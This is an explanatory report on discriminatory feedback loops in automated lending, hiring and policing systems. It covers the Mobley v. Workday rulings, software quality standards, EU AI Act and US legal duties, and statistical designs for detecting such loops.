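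Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, HR Dive reported. Bussing argues in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that an order on 6 March changed little. In June the court let claims under California law go ahead, even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from California. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the court accepted that an agent can be directly liable under that law for its own discrimination.

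The June ruling also kept a claim that the software could infer illness from signs such as gaps in employment. The court dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. These decisions determined only which allegations the plaintiffs may try to prove, not whether Workday's tools discriminate.

The plaintiffs allege that the tools reproduce employers' biases and learn from flawed data (Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). A feedback loop could form if an employer's hires became training data for the program that screened its next applicants. But the 2026 rulings concerned whom the law protects and who can be liable, and did not depend on any effect that grew over time. For now, the case is about discrimination that might reach a very large number of people through one supplier.

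Neither the Dutch authority nor Mobley needed to prove that discrimination had grown over time. The authority could find discrimination once it knew that the model used nationality without good reason. In a disparate-impact claim, a large and unjustified gap can be unlawful even if it stays the same every year. Investigators therefore have little reason to reconstruct how a model changed between versions, unless someone asks them to.

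## How software quality models treat social impact

Inquiries and lawsuits usually begin after a system has harmed people, but a software quality model can prompt developers to look for the harm earlier. Such a model is a structured list of the properties that make software good, with a way to measure each one and a rule for deciding whether the result is acceptable. Most of the properties are technical, such as speed or reliability, but recent models for machine learning also include fairness and effects on society.

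### From a vague quality to a number

*Construction of a quality model for machine learning systems* (Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues, 2021) describes a model built from four elements. An entity is a thing whose quality matters, such as the training data or a trained model. A property is a characteristic of that entity, such as completeness. A measure quantifies the property, and an evaluation rule defines which values are good enough.

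One example is an imputation model, which fills in missing values in a record before another model classifies it. Its correctness is measured by its average relative error, which can be at most 5%. Its stability is measured by the standard deviation of its results between runs, which should be close to zero. One candidate passes with an error of 5% and no variation. Another has an error of only 3% but fails because its standard deviation is 0.2. Without a written rule, a developer might have chosen the second model because it is more accurate.

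The method also lets an organisation combine its measurements into a single score, with a weight for each property. This would be risky for social effects, because a high score for another property could offset a low one for fairness. Suppose a lender gives accuracy a weight of 70% and fairness 30%, and requires a total of 75 out of 100. A system with 95 for accuracy and 40 for fairness would pass with 78.5. A separate minimum for fairness would prevent that.

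### Five views of a system

Siebert and colleagues group entities and their properties into five views:

- The model view covers the type of model and the trained model itself.
- The data view covers the data that developers use for training and testing, and the data that the model receives in operation.
- The system view covers how the ML component works with other software, including programs that monitor its output.
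- The infrastructure view covers the hardware and the software that trains and runs the model.
- The environment view covers the system's environment, including users and society.

A change in the environment can make a model's predictions less accurate, and an ML component can also affect its environment. Siebert and colleagues give resource use and societal discrimination as examples of effects on the environment. However, their table of properties and measures has only one row for society, which lists social impact as the property and "impact on employees" as the only example of a measure. *Towards Guidelines for Assessing Qualities of Machine Learning Systems* (Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper, has the same gap between text and table.

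The scheme does have places for the parts of a discrimination loop, as a lending example shows:

| View | Property | Example measure | What happens in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Absence of bias | Ratios of groups | One group has few past borrowers in the records |
| Model | Fairness | Equalised odds | The model wrongly refuses more people in that group |
| System | Feedback loops (in the text, not the table) | None | The refusals leave gaps in the next training data |
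| Environment | Social impact | Impact on employees | The group gets fewer loans, and some members stop applying |

The model does not connect these rows. Suppose group B makes up 40% of a lender's applicants, and the lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Out of 1,000 applicants, it lends to 360 people in A and 160 in B, so B provides only 31% of the new repayment records. A check of group ratios would detect the shortfall but would not show that the lender's refusals had caused it. A developer could restore B's share to 40% by giving its records more weight. The data would then pass the check but still contain no repayment records for the 240 people in group B whom the lender refused.

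Those missing outcomes also prevent the lender from calculating equalised odds reliably. More generally, Siebert and colleagues say that developers who have correct answers for only some cases need to check carefully how representative the data are. They also note that some fairness measures are incompatible, so a lender that adopts equalised odds from the table may have to give up calibration.

The paper acknowledges that the relationships between quality properties are understudied, but it mainly addresses other gaps. These relationships are the main problem in a feedback loop, because the people responsible for the data and those responsible for the model can each meet their own targets while the loop continues.

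A lender could add a row for the loop under the system view. The entity would be the retraining process, and the measure could be the difference between a group's share of applicants and its share of new training records, before any reweighting. In the example, that difference is 9 percentage points. This measure would show how decisions affect the next dataset, but it would not detect every loop, because a group can have the right share of records even if the lender approves only its safest members.

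Measures of the data alone are easier to standardise. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the European standards organisation ETSI published 18 metrics of data quality for AI in September 2026, and that tests on real datasets found gender bias.

### A model built for purchase orders

The way Siebert and colleagues developed their table helps explain the missing measures. They worked with Fujitsu, whose accounting centre receives purchase order requests and sorts them into three categories. Staff used to sort the requests, until an ML component trained on their past decisions took over. Another program monitored the results, a set of expert rules corrected errors, and the company retrained the component when it made too many mistakes. Fujitsu wanted to save time and money while staying about as accurate as its staff had been.

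Impact on employees is a sensible measure for software that takes over employees' work. But the software in this project made decisions about purchase orders, not about people from different social groups who could become poorer or stop applying after a wrong decision. The researchers therefore had little reason to work out how to measure discrimination.

Fujitsu's research laboratory then tested the model in three small studies, each with six employees. In one, three ML developers, two software developers and a project manager said they already knew and used 77% of 22 properties. In another, people in the same roles said they already used 45% of 34 measures and wanted to use another 28%. They considered 15% too difficult or expensive and 10% unnecessary. In the last study, six developers judged 83% of six measures effective, presumably five of the six.

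These answers suggest that developers find the list familiar and mostly useful. They don't show that using it improves software, and nobody tested it on a system that decides about people. Siebert and colleagues describe the model as specific to its case and say their method for building such models still lacks a comprehensive evaluation. A lender could reuse the method but would need to choose its own entities and measures for social impact.

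### The international standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a series of software quality models. ISO/IEC 25010 covers the software product, ISO/IEC 25019 covers the effects of using it, and ISO/IEC 25059 adapts both kinds of model to AI.

The *ISO/IEC 25059* page on the reference site arc42 summarises the nine main characteristics in ISO/IEC 25010: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. None of them is about treating social groups equally, though safety includes avoiding harm to people and interaction capability includes inclusivity. Interaction capability concerns the people who operate the software. In a bank, it would cover a loan officer or an applicant filling in an online form, but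 not the effect of a refusal on the applicant.

ISO/IEC 25019 (ISO/IEC, 2023) has a wider scope. Its introduction explains that software can affect organisations and society as well as its direct users. The standard divides quality in use into benefit, freedom from risk and acceptability. According to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25019*, freedom from risk includes how far a product reduces potential risk to the environment and "society at large".

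A lender that judges its effect on society at large could overlook harm to a small group. Suppose a new model raises the approval rate by 2 percentage points for 90% of applicants and lowers it by 10 points for the rest. The overall rate still rises by 0.8 points, so the lender has to measure each group separately to detect the harm.

The standard's treatment of changing conditions can also hide a feedback loop. ISO/IEC (2023) defined the context of use as the combination of users, goals, tasks, resources and environment, including the social environment. An evaluation is valid only for a specified context, so the organisation must specify the context again if it changes. This makes sense after a recession or a change in the law, but in a feedback loop the system itself can change the context. If years of refusals reduce group B from 40% of applicants to 30%, and the lender updates the context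 to 30%, its next evaluation will use a baseline that its own system created. The lender should therefore keep the original baseline as well.

The first edition of ISO/IEC 25059, the quality model written for AI, defined societal and ethical risk mitigation as the "degree to which an AI system mitigates potential risk to society" (ISO/IEC, 2023). A note to the definition lists fairness as one part, along with others such as privacy, labour practices and respect for the rule of law. Because the definition concerns reducing potential risk, a lender could argue that it meets the definition by pointing to its precautions, without measuring how lending to each group has changed.

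The standard comes closer to describing a feedback loop when it discusses functional adaptability, which it defines as how accurately a system can learn from data or the results of its earlier actions and use what it has learned in later predictions. More adaptability is usually better, but ISO/IEC warned that a system may reinforce an uncertain choice because it has made that choice before, which can make bad outcomes more likely and strengthen human biases.

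This warning does not mention social groups, and the standard puts adaptability in its model of product quality but societal risk in its model of quality in use. A lender would have to connect the two itself by asking whether learning from its own decisions widens the gap between groups. According to the standard, missing records can also make it harder to assess a system's social impact. This happened in the Dutch benefits investigation.

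The European version, ISO/IEC (2024), uses the same text. A second edition is in preparation, and national standards bodies voted on a draft between December 2025 and March 2026. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, the European copy of that draft, refers to "potential societal or ethical risks" instead of risk to society, so a risk can count as ethical without being a risk to society. Fairness stays in the note. The draft also adds a definition of selection bias, which occurs when data is collected in a way that makes the sample unrepresentative. Repayment records that leave out refused applicants fit this definition.

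ISO lists the second edition as under development, and CEN gives July 2027 as its publication date. The 2023 edition therefore remains current.

### Japan's guideline

Fairness has a more prominent place in AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2022), a voluntary guideline from a Japanese national research institute. The guideline treats fairness as one of three main qualities that a system should achieve for its users, together with safety and performance. Developers first decide what level of each quality the system needs, then work out the levels required for nine internal qualities, such as dataset coverage, the correctness of the trained model and how well quality holds up in operation.

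This procedure connects properties that are separate in Siebert and colleagues' table. A lender that needs a high level of fairness would have to translate that into specific work on its data and model. The guideline's chapter on fairness also covers existing social inequalities and variables that indirectly carry information about a sensitive characteristic. But the guideline lists "social aspects such as ethicalness" separately from the three main qualities, and sets levels only for those three. It covers monitoring and retraining under quality in operation.

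### Whether social impact belongs in a component's model

In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026), Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues argue that ISO/IEC 25059 mixes properties of a whole system with properties of its ML component. Their example is co-existence, a product's ability to share computing resources with other products without harming them. A developer who builds only the model cannot test this, because it depends on what else is running. But the system's designers can turn it into a requirement that the developer can test, such as a limit on the memory the model uses.

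Lewis and colleagues collected 163 quality attributes from three standards and two earlier studies, and merged duplicates into 80 groups. They judged that 44 of these could apply to the component, most of which also applied to the whole system, and that ten others concerned only the system. After further merging and discussion, their model had 30 attributes in seven categories.

There is a strong practical argument for this division of work. The developer of a credit model may work for another company and never see the bank's applicants. Even a developer who knew everything about the model could not know its effect on approvals without knowing how the bank uses it. In the first lending example, approving only applicants with the higher score created a gap of 50 percentage points. A bank that used the same model but approved everyone would have no gap. Neither bank would learn much from a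 developer's certificate that the model has an acceptable social impact.

The division becomes dangerous if nobody takes responsibility for the whole system. The model's developer may check error rates while the bank assumes those checks cover discrimination. Then nobody would measure what happens when loan officers override scores or refused applicants stop applying.

Developers of a component also make choices with large social effects. In Obermeyer and colleagues' study, training a health model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those with the highest scores. Lewis and colleagues' approach could handle this if the hospital required the developer to predict medical need. But a hospital that didn't know about the problem would not set that requirement, and the developer may be the only one able to notice it.

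Lewis and colleagues removed scalability from their quality model for ML components because they considered it mainly a property of the system, even though practitioners often named it as something to test. They do not fully apply this principle to social impact, which depends on the rest of the system at least as much as scalability does. Their model includes fairness, which developers can test on a dataset, but also "Societal and Ethical Risk Consideration", the component's ability to reduce the potential risk of its results to society. This definition closely resembles the one in ISO/IEC 25059, with "ML component" in place of "AI system".

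Their survey of 22 practitioners suggests that this attribute is hard to use. Participants rated it the third most difficult of the 30 to test, after resistance to malicious use and resilience to technical problems. Its category, responsible AI, received the most ratings of "not important". When asked what they test or should test, participants gave 128 answers. About 19% concerned predictive quality, mainly accuracy, and 6% concerned bias, while fairness came up twice.

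Lewis and colleagues suggest that practitioners may consider these tests too difficult for what they achieve, or may assume that someone else handles the issue, for example during data collection. If that assumption is common, separate quality models for data, components and systems could reinforce it, but 22 invited participants are too few to show how common the assumption is.

It is probably best to keep social impact in the system's quality model and derive requirements for the component from it. A bank could require its supplier to report error rates by group, keep every earlier version of the machine-learning model, and provide a copy that the bank can run without retraining. The supplier can meet these requirements without predicting the model's effect on society, and the bank needs the results to measure that effect itself.

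### A measurable property for a lender

Siebert and colleagues' four elements can turn "social impact" into something that a lender can measure. Suppose a lender introduces a scoring system at some branches and keeps its old procedure at others. It could define one property as follows:

| Element | The lender's definition |
|---|---|
| Entity | The whole lending process at branches with the system, including staff and the approval threshold |
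| Property | Effect on the approval gap between groups A and B |
| Measure | Change in the gap at these branches, minus the change at the other branches |
| Evaluation rule | The upper end of the 95% confidence interval must be below 3 percentage points |

The entity is the lending process because the model's effect depends on how the lender uses it. The measure is a difference-in-differences, as in the natural experiments above. The following figures are invented:

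| Branches | Approved before (A, B) | Approved after (A, B) | Gap before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the system | 60%, 50% | 61%, 48% | 10 → 13 points |
| Without the system | 60%, 50% | 60%, 49% | 10 → 11 points |

The estimated effect is (13 − 10) − (11 − 10) = 2 percentage points.

The estimate depends on eight approval rates, each of which varies by chance. If p is an approval rate and n is the number of applicants behind it, the margin of error is

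1.96 × √(Σ p(1 − p)/n),

where the sum runs over all eight rates. With 10,000 applicants behind each rate, this comes to 2.7 points, so the effect could be anywhere from −0.7 to 4.7. With 100,000, the margin falls to 0.9 points.

The evaluation rule matters as much as the measurement. Many organisations would raise an alarm only if the increase were statistically significant. In this example, that rule and the lender's rule lead to opposite decisions:

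| Applicants behind each rate | 95% confidence interval | Fail only if the increase is significant | Pass only if the upper end is below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.7 to 4.7 points | Pass | Fail |
| 100,000 | 1.1 to 2.9 points | Fail | Pass |

The significance rule is easier for lenders with little data to pass, because their margin of error is wide. The lender's rule requires enough data to exclude a large effect, but it also accepts a system that has almost certainly widened the gap. Statistics cannot determine whether 3 points is a reasonable limit, and people from the affected groups might want a lower one. Meeting a limit of any size would not justify a score that deducts points for someone's sex or language, as Svea Ekonomi's did.

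The margin also accounts only for chance in individual decisions, but a branch may get a new manager or lose a large local employer. If such events made the change in the gap vary between branches with a standard deviation of 3 points, the margin with ten branches on each side would be about 2.8 points, even with unlimited applicants at every branch. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 70 branches on each side, more than many lenders have.

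Even a precise estimate would omit several kinds of harm. As in the Eutopia simulation, approval rates leave out people who stop applying. If group B's applications at a branch fall from 1,000 to 800 while its approval rate falls from 50% to 48%, the number of loans falls by almost a quarter, from 500 to 384. Approval rates also don't measure interest rates or whether borrowers could afford their loans.

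The original gap of 10 points cancels out because it was the same at both kinds of branch. That gap may itself result from discrimination, so a lender could pass this test with an effect of zero and still treat group B unlawfully. The lender should report the size of the gap as well as the change in it.

The system can also affect branches that do not use it. If people it refuses apply at those branches, they may lower group B's approval rate there. If this caused the entire 1-point rise in the gap at those branches, the system would have widened the gap at its own branches by 3 points, and the calculation would understate its effect by a third. The lender could check for this by tracking repeat applications across branches. An impact assessment can record such effects alongside the calculated result, and ISO/IEC 42005 provides guidance for these assessments.

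A single estimate cannot show a feedback loop. If the lender repeated the measurement every year and the effect grew from 2 to 3 to 4 points, the cause could be a loop, or it could be that staff had begun to follow the score more often. To test for a loop through the training data, the lender could retrain the model at only some of the branches that use it.

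## Impact assessment and monitoring after release

The European Union's AI Act requires organisations to look for feedback loops, although most of the relevant duties do not apply yet. It does not require a lender to test for a loop by retraining a model at only some branches, and few lenders would do so unless pushed.

### Four duties in the AI Act

The Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include many programs for hiring, credit scoring and policing. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both a provider and a deployer.

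According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". A recital in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* calls this kind of influence a feedback loop. Providers must also take appropriate measures against any bias they find, identify gaps in the data, and state what they assume the data measure. A lender would have to consider that it has no repayment records for people it refused, and the developer of a health score would have to defend using cost as a measure of need.

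The European Commission's *Article 15* directly addresses feedback loops, but only in high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Providers of these systems must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must mitigate any loops that remain.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Most private employers that buy hiring software are therefore exempt. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment must describe:

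- how the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The deployer sends the results of the assessment to the national supervisor. The deployer could complete every item in the assessment without measuring any outcome by group. It must update the assessment if it thinks something has changed, but a deployer that does not track outcomes may not notice the change. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so member states may require more rigorous assessments.

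The European Commission's *Article 72* sets out the EU AI Act's rule that providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The Commission's *Recital 155* describes this monitoring as key to dealing with risks from systems that keep learning after release. But the provider of a credit model may never see who was refused or who stopped applying, and Article 72 states only that deployers "may" supply data. The article also exempts sensitive operational data held by police. If that includes records of where officers patrolled and what they found, the supplier of a patrol program could lack the data it needs to test for a feedback loop.

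### What applies in December 2026

An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of these duties. Its recitals, in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), blame delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision. The new dates below come from the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026):

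| Article | Who must act | Start date for uses such as hiring, credit and policing |
|---|---|---|
| 10: bias in data | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 15: feedback loops | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 27: rights assessment | Some deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| 72: monitoring after release | Provider | 2 August 2026 |

Articles 10 and 15 will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2028. The monitoring duty in Article 72 was not postponed, and ComplexDiscovery reported that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still stood. The duty therefore formally applies already, but it has little practical effect because the Omnibus postponed both the rules that define high-risk systems and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans.

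Systems already in use when the high-risk rules start will fall under them only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank could launch a credit model in November 2027, refit it every year to new repayment records, and argue that its design had never changed. The European Commission has advised providers to anticipate how a high-risk system will evolve, and has said that a substantial modification may require a new conformity assessment. This advice doesn't settle whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

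### Whether retraining counts as learning

The same uncertainty affects Article 15. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read "continue to learn" in the clause on feedback loops as online learning, in which a model updates continuously as data arrive. Most of the simulated lenders described above fit a model, use it for a while and then fit a new one. On a narrow reading, the clause would not cover them.

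A guide by Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends treating systems that developers update by retraining as systems that continue to learn. The guide is not binding, but AESIA has announced that its guides will provide a basis for the Commission's own. This broader reading makes more sense. A model refitted every January to the repayments of people it approved lacks repayment data on the people it rejected, as does one that updates every night, and a developer should not be able to avoid the duty by retraining less often.

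If courts prefer the narrow reading, Article 10 would still offer some protection, because it covers training data however often the provider retrains. But Article 10 does not cover feedback loops that operate without new training data. Nolte and colleagues suggest that these may fall under Article 15's general requirement of consistent accuracy, since a model's decisions can change the population until its predictions are no longer accurate.

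But a feedback loop can also make a model more accurate. In the earlier example of risk-based interest rates, the first model predicted repayment rates of 70% for group A and 30% for group B, and its use moved the actual rates to 74% and 26%. The model's average squared error for each group is p(1 − p) + (p − q)², where p is the actual rate and q the predicted one. This error fell from 0.210 to 0.194 in both groups, so a provider that monitored only accuracy would have recorded an improvement, even though the gap between their repayment rates grew from 40 percentage points to 48.

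### ISO/IEC 42005

The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society. It is voluntary and has a wider scope than Article 27. Any organisation can use it at any stage of a system's life. It covers benefits, foreseeable misuse and system failures as well as the intended use. It advises organisations to decide who carries out and approves an assessment, what triggers one, and when to review it. The documentation should describe the system, its data and model, the setting it operates in, the people it affects, and the measures taken in response.

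The standard does not set a limit for an acceptable gap between groups, so two lenders could follow it equally well and reach opposite decisions about the same model. How useful it is for detecting feedback depends on how specific the organisation's answers are. An entry such as "Refused applicants may be discouraged" does not require the lender to do anything. A more useful entry would name the measure (applications per 1,000 adults in each group), its level before launch, the person who checks it every quarter, and the size of fall that would trigger an investigation.

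### Indirect discrimination in American law

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act's rules on feedback loops, so the pressure to look for them comes mainly from discrimination law. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The consumer-finance regulator followed with a change to its credit rules in 2026.

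Rejected applicants can still sue for disparate impact, as Derek Mobley has done, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. The order mainly makes a federal investigation less likely, which matters because applicants rarely have the data to detect a gap between groups.

California's employment regulations on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep relevant records for four years, a period that could cover several retrainings of a system. They also allow courts to consider whether an employer tested for bias. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and has required them to tell workers and applicants about its use. By contrast, under a Texas law that took effect the same month, a disparate impact alone does not prove an intent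 to discriminate.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 requiring regular impact assessments for systems used in important decisions, but in 2025 legislators postponed it. A second executive order, in December 2025, criticised that law by name and set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Whether mandatory audits change anything

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known test of a mandatory audit. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants.

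These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool meets that test, so an outsider cannot tell a violation from an exemption. In a 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible for enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but state auditors who reviewed the same companies found at least 17 potential cases.

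Even full compliance might not change hiring, because the law does not require an employer to act on a poor result it publishes. The rules also allow an audit to pool data from several employers, which can hide gaps, as in the pymetrics records. A yearly comparison of selection rates cannot separate the effect of retraining from a change in who applied.

Meta's settlement over housing adverts, which specified a measure and a limit, produced clearer results. In the outside test by Imana and colleagues, the correction worked for housing adverts but made little difference to job and credit adverts, where Meta applies it voluntarily. This evidence comes from one company and one outside study, but it suggests that a duty to stay below a limit does more than a duty to publish. There is no comparable evidence on Article 27 because nobody has yet had to carry out an assessment under it.

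### A design that could detect a loop

To detect a feedback loop, an organisation needs several years of data from before launch on applications, decisions and outcomes by group, so that it can see existing trends. It should keep this baseline unchanged. It should also archive every version of the model, the data used to build it, and a record of when staff overrode it.

A large lender could divide its branches at random into four groups. The first keeps the old procedure, and the second uses a model that the lender never retrains. The third and fourth use models retrained every year. The third group's model is retrained only on applicants it approved, while the fourth group's is also retrained on a small random share of applicants whom it would have refused but the lender approved anyway. To keep the comparison fair, the lender makes these random approvals in all three groups that use a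 model and excludes them when it measures the approval gap. Each retrained model learns only from its own group's records, so that the records don't mix as they did in the Los Angeles trial.

With invented figures, the approval gap between groups A and B might develop like this:

| Branches | Gap in year 1 | Gap in year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Old procedure | 10 points | 10 points |
| Model never retrained | 12 | 13 |
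| Model retrained on its own approvals | 12 | 18 |
| Model retrained with random approvals included | 12 | 14 |

Introducing the system widened the gap by 2 points in the first year. By the fifth year, the gap was 4 points wider under the model that learned only from its own approvals than under the one that also learned from random approvals, which suggests a feedback loop through the training data. The extra point under the unchanged model arose instead either because the model had become less accurate over time or because its decisions had changed who applies and with what record.

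A lender too small to run four sets of branches can instead run its old and new models on the same applications, at almost no cost. Suppose the first model produces a gap of 12 points among applicants from the year it was introduced. If the fifth model produces a gap of 15 points among those applicants and 18 among current ones, then 3 points of the increase come from changes in the model and 3 from changes in the applicants. The lender can use this comparison to decide where to look for a feedback loop, though it does not prove that one exists.

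Approval gaps also need checking against outcomes that the system does not influence. The Colorado child-protection trial used hospital visits, and police can use victim surveys. A lender can check whether people it refused later repaid other lenders, though this fails if every lender uses the same model.

An organisation with only one office has to compare periods instead of places. Short alternating periods will not isolate a feedback loop if the records and the people carry over from one to the next. A staggered launch in random order works better, as long as some areas wait for years. If the system turns out to be beneficial, those areas go without the benefit while they wait. An agency with results like Colorado's would find it hard to justify leaving some families without the score for five more years.

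### How long detection takes

A loop shows up as growth in a gap, so the number of measurements matters as well as their size. Let m be the margin of error on one year's difference between two sets of branches, and T the number of annual measurements. If a straight line describes the trend and the yearly errors are independent, the margin of error on its slope is

m × √(12 / (T(T² − 1))).

Suppose each set of branches receives 10,000 applications a year from group A and approves 60% of them. It approves 50% of those from group B. The margins on annual growth, in percentage points, are then:

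| Annual measurements | 10,000 applications a year from B | 1,000 applications a year from B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the example above, the loop added 4 points between the first year and the fifth, or 1 point a year. With the larger group B, the lender would probably detect this increase after five years but not after three. With the smaller group B, five years would not be enough. Local events that affect whole branches would widen all these margins, so the lender also needs many branches in each set.

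Random approvals give even less information per year. If the lender refuses 20,000 people a year and approves 2% of them at random, it makes 400 extra loans. If 240 of these go to group A and 160 to group B, and about 60% are repaid, the lender can estimate the difference between the groups' repayment rates only to within 10 percentage points. Pooling four years of loans would halve that margin but make any change during those years harder to detect.

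These timescales are awkward for regulators and companies because a lender may replace its whole system before the evidence is available. Several lenders could pool their estimates if they first calculated the gap separately for each lender.

### When nobody records race or sex

All of these comparisons require knowing who belongs to which group. European data protection law treats ethnic origin, but not sex, as a special category of data, which organisations may process only in limited circumstances. The Omnibus added Article 4a to the AI Act, which allows providers and deployers to process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For deployers, and for providers of systems that are not high-risk, the article again specifically mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs, but it does not require them to look for bias. Police forces could also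 rely on the article, according to answers the Council of the EU published while the law was still a proposal.

Its safeguards suit a single audit better than long-term monitoring. The organisation must not give other parties access to the data, which complicates an outside audit. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A lender could still keep yearly totals by group, which are enough to track a trend. But once it had deleted the ethnicity data, it could not test how a new model treats past applicants from different ethnic groups.

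If people do not state their group, researchers can estimate it from names or addresses. Errors in these estimates usually shrink the measured gap in approval rates. Suppose 80% of the people labelled A really belong to A, the same is true for B, and the errors are unrelated to approval. The measured gap is (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.6 times the true one, so a gap of 10 points looks like 6. If a better method later raises the accuracy to 90%, the same gap looks like 8. A lender could mistake that increase for a feedback loop, so it should apply one method to all years. If the credit model also uses addresses, errors in estimates based on them are related to approval, and this calculation no longer holds.

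Asking people directly avoids these errors but creates others. Many people do not answer, as in the pymetrics records, and those who do may differ from the rest. Asking after the decision, through a separate organisation, might reassure people that their answers cannot be used against them.

### Deciding at random

If a lender randomly approves only applicants it would otherwise refuse, the main risk is default. In Liu and colleagues' model, loans to applicants just below the lender's break-even point can still help borrowers on average, even though the lender loses money on them. But the lender's estimates may be wrong, which is why it runs the experiment. It can start just below its usual threshold and move down only if enough borrowers repay. This protects applicants better than a lottery among everyone refused, but it takes longer to find creditworthy people whom the lender's model has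 rated very low.

Random checks on benefit claims burden claimants, but an agency that already checks 100 claims a month could choose ten of them by lot without increasing the total. Everyone would have the same chance of a random check, and the results would show how common errors are in each group, including among claims the model rates as low-risk. The checks should not stop anyone's payments, and the official who carries them out should not see the claimant's nationality.

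Random patrols are easier to defend than random arrests, especially if officers have instructions like those in Pittsburgh. Randomizing bail decisions could keep someone in jail by chance, so researchers can use differences between judges instead. If a court assigns cases at random and some judges release more people than others, researchers can use the additional releases to learn how some of the people stricter judges would have detained behave. The researchers don't randomize the bail decisions themselves, but they cannot learn from this method what would happen if defendants whom every judge detains were released.
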